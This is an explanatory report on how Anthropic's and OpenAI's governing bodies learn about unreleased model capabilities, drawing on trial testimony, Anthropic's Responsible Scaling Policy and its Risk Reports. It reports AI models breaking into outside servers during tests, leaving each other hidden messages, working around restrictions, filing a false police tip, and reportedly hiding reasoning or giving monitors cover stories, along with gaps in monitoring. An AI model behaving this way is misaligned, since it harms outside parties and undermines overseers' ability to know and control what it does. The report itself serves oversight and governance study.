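# What an AI Lab's Governing Body Must Be Told About Unreleased Capabilities

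## Who governs an AI lab, and what can its staff know that its directors do not?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each has a governing body, a small group with legal authority over its managers. This can be a board of directors, a committee of the board, or a separate trust or nonprofit with power over the board. Most of its members do not work at the lab, so they rely on the staff to tell them what a new model can do. The staff may have used the model for weeks or months before telling them. This delay matters because some of these models can do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's servers.

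In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive's team hires everyone else. Explaining why it departed from this pattern, Anthropic points out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the main pressures on a board all favor shareholders' financial interests. Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept this structure and put a body with a public purpose above it.

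### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it listed its shares, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes for the remaining seats. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), this gives the trust four seats on a board of seven and the founders effective control of the other three.

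The trust has five seats and had four trustees in October 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists them: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive and the trust's chair; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist. The commentator Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If so, a report to the trust has to explain what test results mean, because a score for a model's skill at finding software flaws means little to a reader who cannot tell whether it is alarming.

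The board also had a vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous seat-by-seat account, reports that Jay Kreps, one of the directors chosen by the trust, resigned in May. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen: the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president and the board's chair; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had no majority in practice that autumn, although it was entitled to one.

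The trust's power over one of its four directors is limited, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. If the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries Reuters' reading of the filing, reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

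Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. The filing gives the committee a role in overseeing model safety and security, but according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), decisions on particular models are made below the committee. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's published rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans to develop or deploy are acceptable. The one exception is when Anthropic wants to proceed largely on the argument that its models add little to risks that other companies' models create anyway, in which case the board and the trust must both approve the written assessment, called the Risk Report.

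Otherwise the directors can apparently stop a model only as any board could, by overruling or replacing the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. The trust's power is less direct. It can change the directors, and it gets advance notice of certain corporate actions, including, as loops notes, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

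### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set the terms on which the state would not oppose the company's restructuring. Under those terms, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

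Of the governing bodies at the two labs, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most explicit power over a model. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the lab's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the safety and security information that those directors receive. If managers have not told the company's directors about a finding, this right does not entitle him to hear about it either.

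In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards and testing, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. His appointment gave the Foundation a second director with no seat on the company's board. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) listed having two such directors as a condition due within a year of the restructuring.

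For most models, the SSC is a backstop. According to Stokel-Walker, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place decides. But Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony and also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. The SSC's members are part-time directors who depend on the people they supervise for their facts.

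### What becomes known between training and release

An unreleased capability is something a model can do that people inside the lab know about, or could know about, before the public can use the model. For example, Mills (2026) mentions in *AI employees sound alarm*, a November report for Axios, that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased research version of Claude.

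Knowledge of an unreleased model's abilities builds up in stages, starting with very few people. During training, engineers adjust the model over weeks or months and test intermediate versions. The researchers on the run are the first to see an ability appear, and often the only ones. They are also the first who could notice a capability jump, meaning a large gain over the previous model or the lab's own forecast. Suppose one model completes 10 of 100 difficult hacking tasks, the lab expects its successor to complete 20, and it completes 60. A director who is told only the figure of 60 cannot tell that the result is a surprise without knowing the forecast.

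In the evaluation stage, the lab deliberately tests the model, including for dangerous abilities. At Anthropic, a specialist group called the Frontier Red Team analyzes before each release whether a model could help cyberattackers. The results go to the safety staff and then to the executives who must decide what to do. The lab also compares the model with its capability thresholds, which are levels of ability defined in advance at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision, such as OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber operations. Not For Private Gain recounts that when OpenAI's model Astra approached that level in 2026, the company paused some training and evaluation work, and that it later gave Astra the rating. A model can cross a threshold without a jump, by improving gradually as forecast, and it can also jump in an ability for which nobody has set a threshold.

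The next stage is internal deployment, when the lab uses the model for its own coding and research. Far more employees now see the model at work, on longer and messier tasks than any test contains. But one engineer sees the model take a strange shortcut, another sees it finish a week's work overnight, and no one knows about all of these observations unless somebody collects them. The last stage is release, when customers, rivals, outside researchers and officials can try the model themselves, and a director can find out about it from the news.

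The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July shows how much information can stay at the lower levels of a company. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from statements by OpenAI and its researchers. In May a team noticed that AI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on separate tasks, were leaving each other messages on an improvised board, but the team did not understand the significance. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

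Nobody knew some of this, although OpenAI could have found out. It had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they did not run on these evaluations. A handful of staff knew other parts, and they made several decisions that seem in hindsight like ones someone more senior should have made. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures. The coalition opposes OpenAI and interprets the record harshly, but the dates and the advice of June 27 do not depend on its interpretation.

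### Why the gap matters now

By November 2026, people inside AI labs were openly worried about the gap between the models their companies had and the ones they sold. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. These anonymous sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and said that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a cover story. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

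Some of these claims are better supported than others. The Riemann proof is public evidence that the unreleased models exist and are strong. The accounts of failed containment and out-of-touch executives rest on the sources' word, and frightened employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones do. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Still, the complaint about executives matters for directors, who usually get their information from them. OpenAI's board cited a lack of candor when it dismissed Altman in 2023.

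Mills also reports a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. That would remove the event that many checks depend on. Anthropic's red-team analysis comes before a release, and the SSC's best-known power is to halt one. The SSC would keep its authority over unreleased models, since its remit includes model development, but there would no longer be a release for which the company had to ask its permission.

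### Three flows of information

News of a dangerous capability can go to the governing body, to government or to the public, and people often treat a promise to inform one of these as if it covered the others. Information for the public includes the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor, requiring developers to adopt a safety plan of their choice and communicate honestly about it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, his group accused the company of breaking the law with that model. If the state's attorney general agrees, OpenAI could face a fine, but this would not undo the release.

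Government gets some information earlier, though often not about unreleased capabilities. Under its memorandum with California, the OpenAI Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company. This notice protects the state's say over who owns and runs OpenAI and does not cover recent model test results. Senior managers also meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

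Reports to the governing body differ from other reports because directors can still change the decision. They can ask for another test, restrict internal use, delay a training run or overrule the chief executive without first proving to a court or an agency that anyone has broken a rule. That power is most useful while the decision is still open. Between June 27 and July 7, a director who knew what OpenAI's responders knew could have asked why the evaluations were going ahead. By July 21, the public and law enforcement also knew, and the SSC's job was to oversee the investigation.

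## What has happened when directors were told late or not at all?

OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 is the best-documented case, because several people involved have since testified under oath. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued over its conversion to a for-profit company, and the case went to trial in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk sought tens of billions of dollars and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a rival. Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted to make the directors who fired him look careless. Some of the testimony helped each side.

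In those years a nonprofit board oversaw the for-profit company. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sat on it with several outside directors. When former directors complain that nobody told "the board" something, they mean the outside directors.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was a director at the time, said on a 2024 podcast that the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She later repeated this under oath and said she wasn't surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

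Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has children with Musk and his lawyers called her. Her answers in court also often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But her account matches that of Toner, who has no such tie to Musk.

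OpenAI's replies have disputed whether this mattered, but not that it happened. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT was released as a research project. It was built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Staff also expected little of it. The highest guess in an office betting pool on first-week users was reportedly 100,000.

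This is a fair defense on capability, because the people who kept quiet may honestly have thought they had nothing to report. But they badly misjudged how the public would respond. Managers told to report important releases would probably have left out ChatGPT, but they would have had to include it if the rule covered every public release.

### Safety approvals for GPT-4

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed new models and features. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which was not released until the following March. Toner later learned, reportedly by asking for the paperwork, that it had approved only one. The unapproved features are said to have let users retrain the model for particular tasks and run it as a personal assistant. This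 account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders.

Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Tasha McCauley, another outside director, reportedly heard about it from an employee who took her aside as she left a board meeting. People at the company knew the facts in both cases, but the outside directors learned them only because one of them asked for documents in the first case and an employee spoke up in the second.

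Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* also quotes Toner as saying that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they were working. According to Robertson and colleagues, she also testified that the safety committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If so, even directors who were correctly told that the committee had approved a feature might have read too much into that approval. They would also have needed to know what the committee had tested.

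Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who depicted him as dishonest, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Newsday. Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact. These statements address his character but don't rebut the specific claim about the three enhancements. That claim is strong because documents could show whether the committee approved the features.

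### GPT-4 Turbo and the memo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her the model did not need to go through the safety committee. According to AI Directory, Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, gave a different account from Altman's, and the model went through the committee anyway. OpenAI has since said the matter was not a big deal.

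The outside directors heard about this from Sutskever, in a memo he wrote at their request that fall. His sworn account of the memo, given on October 1, 2025, is public in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. The memo ran to 52 pages and accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever sent it only to the three remaining outside directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, using a form of email that disappears after reading because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

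Sutskever's answers under questioning showed that the memo was weaker than it must have looked to its recipients. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to several other people named in the memo, and said that doing so had not occurred to him. He said he had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed a safety review of the model, but realized in hindsight that he did not. He also did not know whether the review had taken place. He concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

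Sutskever's testimony is credible because it mostly embarrasses him. He still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which might have made him less critical of Altman, but he did not withdraw the memo's accusations.

He also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". So one director had serious doubts about the chief executive for a year before the others received them in writing.

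### The letter about a research advance

Days after Altman's dismissal, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. This would have been a rare case of staff telling directors directly about an unreleased capability. But The Verge reported, also citing an unnamed source, that the board never received such a letter.

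Toner, one of the directors who made the decision, told the podcast that the cause was years of dishonesty and that no technological advance had frightened the board. A law firm that later investigated found that worries about the pace of development had not led to the decision. The letter may exist, but it probably had little to do with the firing.

### The firing and the review

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI announced that "a deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. Over the following weekend, in a milder statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the company told employees that the dismissal came from a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the board to resign,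 and Altman returned within five days.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributes Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

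The finding about safety concerns the directors' motive, though OpenAI's defenders often cite it as if it settled the matter. A board can fire a chief executive because it no longer believes what he tells it, and some of what he told it may still have been about safety. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, so the directors believed that Altman's lack of candor was hindering their work. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether they were right, because WilmerHale reportedly delivered its findings orally and wrote no report. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

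The trial testimony supports both the complaint about information and the complaint about the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that the directors oversaw the company mainly through the information they received, and that they had little confidence in it. It also reports that Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's safety policy. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had supported it at least once, so she had a personal stake in the conflict by the time she voted.

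Murati is perhaps the most useful witness, because she faulted both sides. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she also wanted Altman back and testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

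### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Most of the public evidence about Anthropic comes from the company itself. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that some of its strongest models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

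Anthropic later assessed the models' behavior as misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never attempted to conceal evidence. The company expected no such behavior in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when it edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. A director who received only the overall judgment would have missed this result, which is more worrying for anyone deciding how to test the next model.

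On October 9 Anthropic described a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

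In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had been on sale since October 2025. A rule requiring reports only about new models, or only when a model crossed a capability threshold, would not have covered this incident.

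The public record doesn't show whether or when anyone told Anthropic's outside directors or the LTBT about the tip or the other October cases. The Amodeis sit on the board, so part of it presumably knew before the announcement. Among the other directors, the two members of the safety and risk committee were the natural people to tell. They may have heard on the day staff found the tip or read about it in October.

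The police complaint also combines two delays with different remedies. For part of the two months, the tip may have sat in unread logs. For the rest, people at Anthropic knew about it but had not yet told the police. A reporting deadline shortens only the second delay.

### Four kinds of failure

Together, the two labs' cases show four ways directors can end up uninformed or ineffective. Nobody may notice the problem, somebody may notice but not report it, somebody may report it misleadingly, or the board may know and not act. A reporting rule would help much more with some of these failures than others.

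Staff cannot report a problem that nobody has noticed. They could not have told directors about the false tip until they found it, or about the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI traced it to its own models. A rule can still help if it requires staff to tell directors what goes unmonitored, such as the evaluations behind that attack.

A reporting rule helps most when someone has noticed a problem but not reported it. This happened with ChatGPT's release and the India test. It may also have happened with OpenAI's decisions to continue its evaluations in June and July 2026, if nobody told the SSC about them. In each case employees had the facts, and a rule could have specified what had to be reported and by whom.

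But the duty should not depend on whether that person finds the event important, since hardly anyone at OpenAI thought ChatGPT was important. Staff also need a way to reach the board that doesn't go through the chief executive. Sutskever was a director and the chief scientist, and he was still afraid to let Altman know what he was telling the other directors. A junior engineer would have had more to fear. OpenAI's new board created an anonymous hotline for staff in 2024, which at least gives such a person a way to report concerns.

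Misleading reports are harder to deal with than late or missing ones. The directors did receive a report about GPT-4's approvals, but by Toner's account it was wrong, so a duty to report would not have helped by itself. A duty to attach the safety committee's written decision might have, because that is roughly how Toner discovered the discrepancy. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, Murati's account reached the directors through Sutskever, who had not checked any of it, and they apparently had no routine way to ask the safety committee themselves. A rule can make false reports easier to catch by giving directors the original documents and access to the people who wrote them, but a director still has to check the reports against them.

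A reporting rule cannot make a board act on what it knows. OpenAI's outside directors learned about ChatGPT in November 2022 and, it seems, about the GPT-4 approvals and the India test not long afterward. They dismissed Altman a year later, in a hurry and largely on unverified evidence. The testimony from that year describes alarm and a loss of trust, but no formal demand for written notice before each release, which the directors had the authority to make. A dated written report would at least have recorded what they knew and when, and given them stronger evidence than screenshots to show the employees and investors who wanted Altman back.

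## What have labs promised to tell their governing bodies?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists several things that managers must send to the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or both. A weakness of most of these promises is that managers decide first and tell the directors afterward, often with no deadline. OpenAI relies more on its directors' rights to attend meetings and ask questions, and its directors apparently never demanded written notice before each release.

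### How a Risk Report reaches Anthropic's directors

The main document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes the dangers its models pose, its safeguards and its reasons for carrying on. It publishes one every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. Once both have approved the report, they must "promptly" share their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the LTBT.

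The internal feedback may be the most useful part of this package because it shows which experts objected and why, while a finished report presents a settled conclusion. Toner reportedly had to ask for comparable papers at OpenAI, while Anthropic's directors should get them without asking. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also receive outsiders' comments before deciding, but the policy doesn't require them to share those comments with the directors.

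It is unclear how many days "promptly" allows, and the policy doesn't guarantee that directors see the report before the public does. When Anthropic uses formal external reviewers, it sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Directors therefore normally read the report before any outside review exists. Anthropic plans to work toward finishing the review first, and may later require this.

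A report can also be out of date when it arrives. It covers Anthropic's models as of a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report, published on August 14, covered models as of July 15. If Anthropic had started using a riskier model internally on July 16, it could have left that model out of the report. The next report was not due until February 2027, seven months later. The governing body might have learned of the model sooner through other channels, but the reports did not have to mention it before then.

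Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance in July so that it could write more thorough reports without having to add recent events at short notice. That trade is sensible for a public document, but an early, incomplete version is more useful to directors because they can still change the decision.

An earlier change also moved the board further from the testing. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic decided against having the board approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Part-time directors would have struggled to keep up, but advance approval would at least have told them what staff were looking for.

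### When the directors must approve first

The order is reversed when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is a marginal risk analysis, the argument that rivals' models create much the same danger anyway. The board and the LTBT must then both approve the Risk Report before Anthropic goes ahead.

If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, the report must add a comparison of rivals' capabilities and safeguards with Anthropic's own. It must also explain how that comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and push for regulation. Directors would then have a good basis for saying no while they could still affect the outcome.

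Someone has to judge whether the argument played "a major role", and the policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves the report with the chief executive. If these two conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the comparison with rivals, and the decision stays with them. Their conclusion about the model, even if reached in good faith, would therefore also determine who makes the decision.

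These ratings are loosely worded. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) was inclined to call the risk "medium" and doubted that anyone had a strict definition of the three grades. If there is no strict definition, directors can't easily check whether managers have picked the right grade.

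### Which internal models count

A Risk Report must cover every model that Anthropic has released. It must also cover a model in internal use if Anthropic has determined that the model's possible risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Misalignment here means, roughly, that the model acts in ways its developers would reject. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

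These conditions leave out some things a director would want to know. An internal model could become far better at breaking into computers, or at helping someone design a biological weapon, and that alone would meet neither condition. The omission makes some sense because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, but an unreleased model's hacking skill is still a danger if its test environment fails to contain it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, and Anthropic's models broke into real systems in the same way.

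Anthropic told Axios that it internally trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it doesn't intend to release. Most of these are probably unremarkable, but directors have to take that on trust because the policy doesn't entitle them to a list of the models that staff considered and left out.

Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those of every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. This is the policy's firmest deadline for disclosing information about an unreleased model, but there is no deadline for making the determination. If staff begin using a model on March 1 and Anthropic determines on April 15 that it is significantly riskier, the analysis is due by May 15, 75 days after use began. Directors have no right to see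 the analysis before it is published.

The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed this rule's 30-day deadline for its model Mythos under version 3.0 of the policy. It also suggests that early access for a small set of outside customers may have counted as a public deployment, which would have made publication due immediately. Its author called this a potential discrepancy, and the second argument depends on what "public" means. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the rules on these updates. The dispute shows how hard it is for an outsider to establish a breach when the starting date depends on how the company interprets an event.

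### What the August 2026 report contained

The August report is the best test so far of what directors learn through this process. Its public version runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and both bodies received the full version if managers followed the policy. The report described two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Anthropic's existing Mythos models. Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5, and staff were using it heavily, but Anthropic did not plan to release it.

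Anthropic said Model 2 did not show a capability jump as large as the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The measurements that thezvi reports are mixed. On Anthropic's general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. On CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

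A director who saw only the index would think that little had happened, while one who saw only CoBench would think that a model nobody outside Anthropic could use had covered about a third of the remaining distance from Mythos 5 to a replacement for the researchers. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and had not bothered with general skills, which would explain the difference. The public knows about the difference because Anthropic reported both results, but a summary for busy directors might easily have included only one.

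Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the review that takes place before staff start using a new model. Mowshowitz welcomed the section, but by his account the review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people at the company. The evidence comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model, since the final one has only just finished training. As an added precaution for Model 2, Anthropic first allowed limited use in places with better controls.

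The policy does not involve directors in this review. If Anthropic starts using a model that requires coverage in a Risk Report before the next one is due, that next report must explain how managers made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Directors can learn about the decision from the report, but by then the model will already have been in use. If Anthropic never meant to release the model, as with Model 2, directors also have no later decision about a public launch to weigh in on.

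In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. That is ample time to report to the board, and if managers chose to do so, directors could object before one of the riskiest internal uses begins.

The report disclosed gaps in what Anthropic can see. Automated monitors check samples of the models' internal work and pass the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. Some kinds of use go unmonitored, and Anthropic acknowledged that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict which. Anthropic also listed lapses, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Directors need this information because staff can't report an incident that no monitor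 recorded. thezvi adds that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back.

A candid report can still be wrong. In August Anthropic also said it thought it should have rated the misalignment risk "low" the previous February, not "very low". Directors had therefore relied on the original rating for about half a year. The policy has no rule for sending them a correction between reports.

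The LTBT could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did review parts of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on October 20, 67 days after the report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

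METR's second review, of the section on automated research, came out on November 5 and was more critical. In August Anthropic had said its progress had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2"; a factor of 2 would cross one of its capability thresholds. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

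"Less than 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97. A director who assumed 1.2 would have seen no urgency, while one who saw 1.97 would have asked for another report within weeks. The directors were entitled to the unredacted version, so they could have done METR's calculation themselves, though probably few part-time directors would.

### The threshold Anthropic met between two reports

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would meet it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if its progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

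Staff have found this threshold hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July version made clear that progress must actually speed up, so the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. The board has to approve such changes, so directors should at least have known that the definition was changing.

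Zinner compared Anthropic's stock market filings from the fall, in which the public could follow the company's changing view. In the first, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it stated in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the whole company.

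*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said on November 19, the day of the stock market listing, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, presumably the plans attached to the threshold. Those plans include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and more systematic alignment tests of its models. In the November 10 filing, though, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The listing raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

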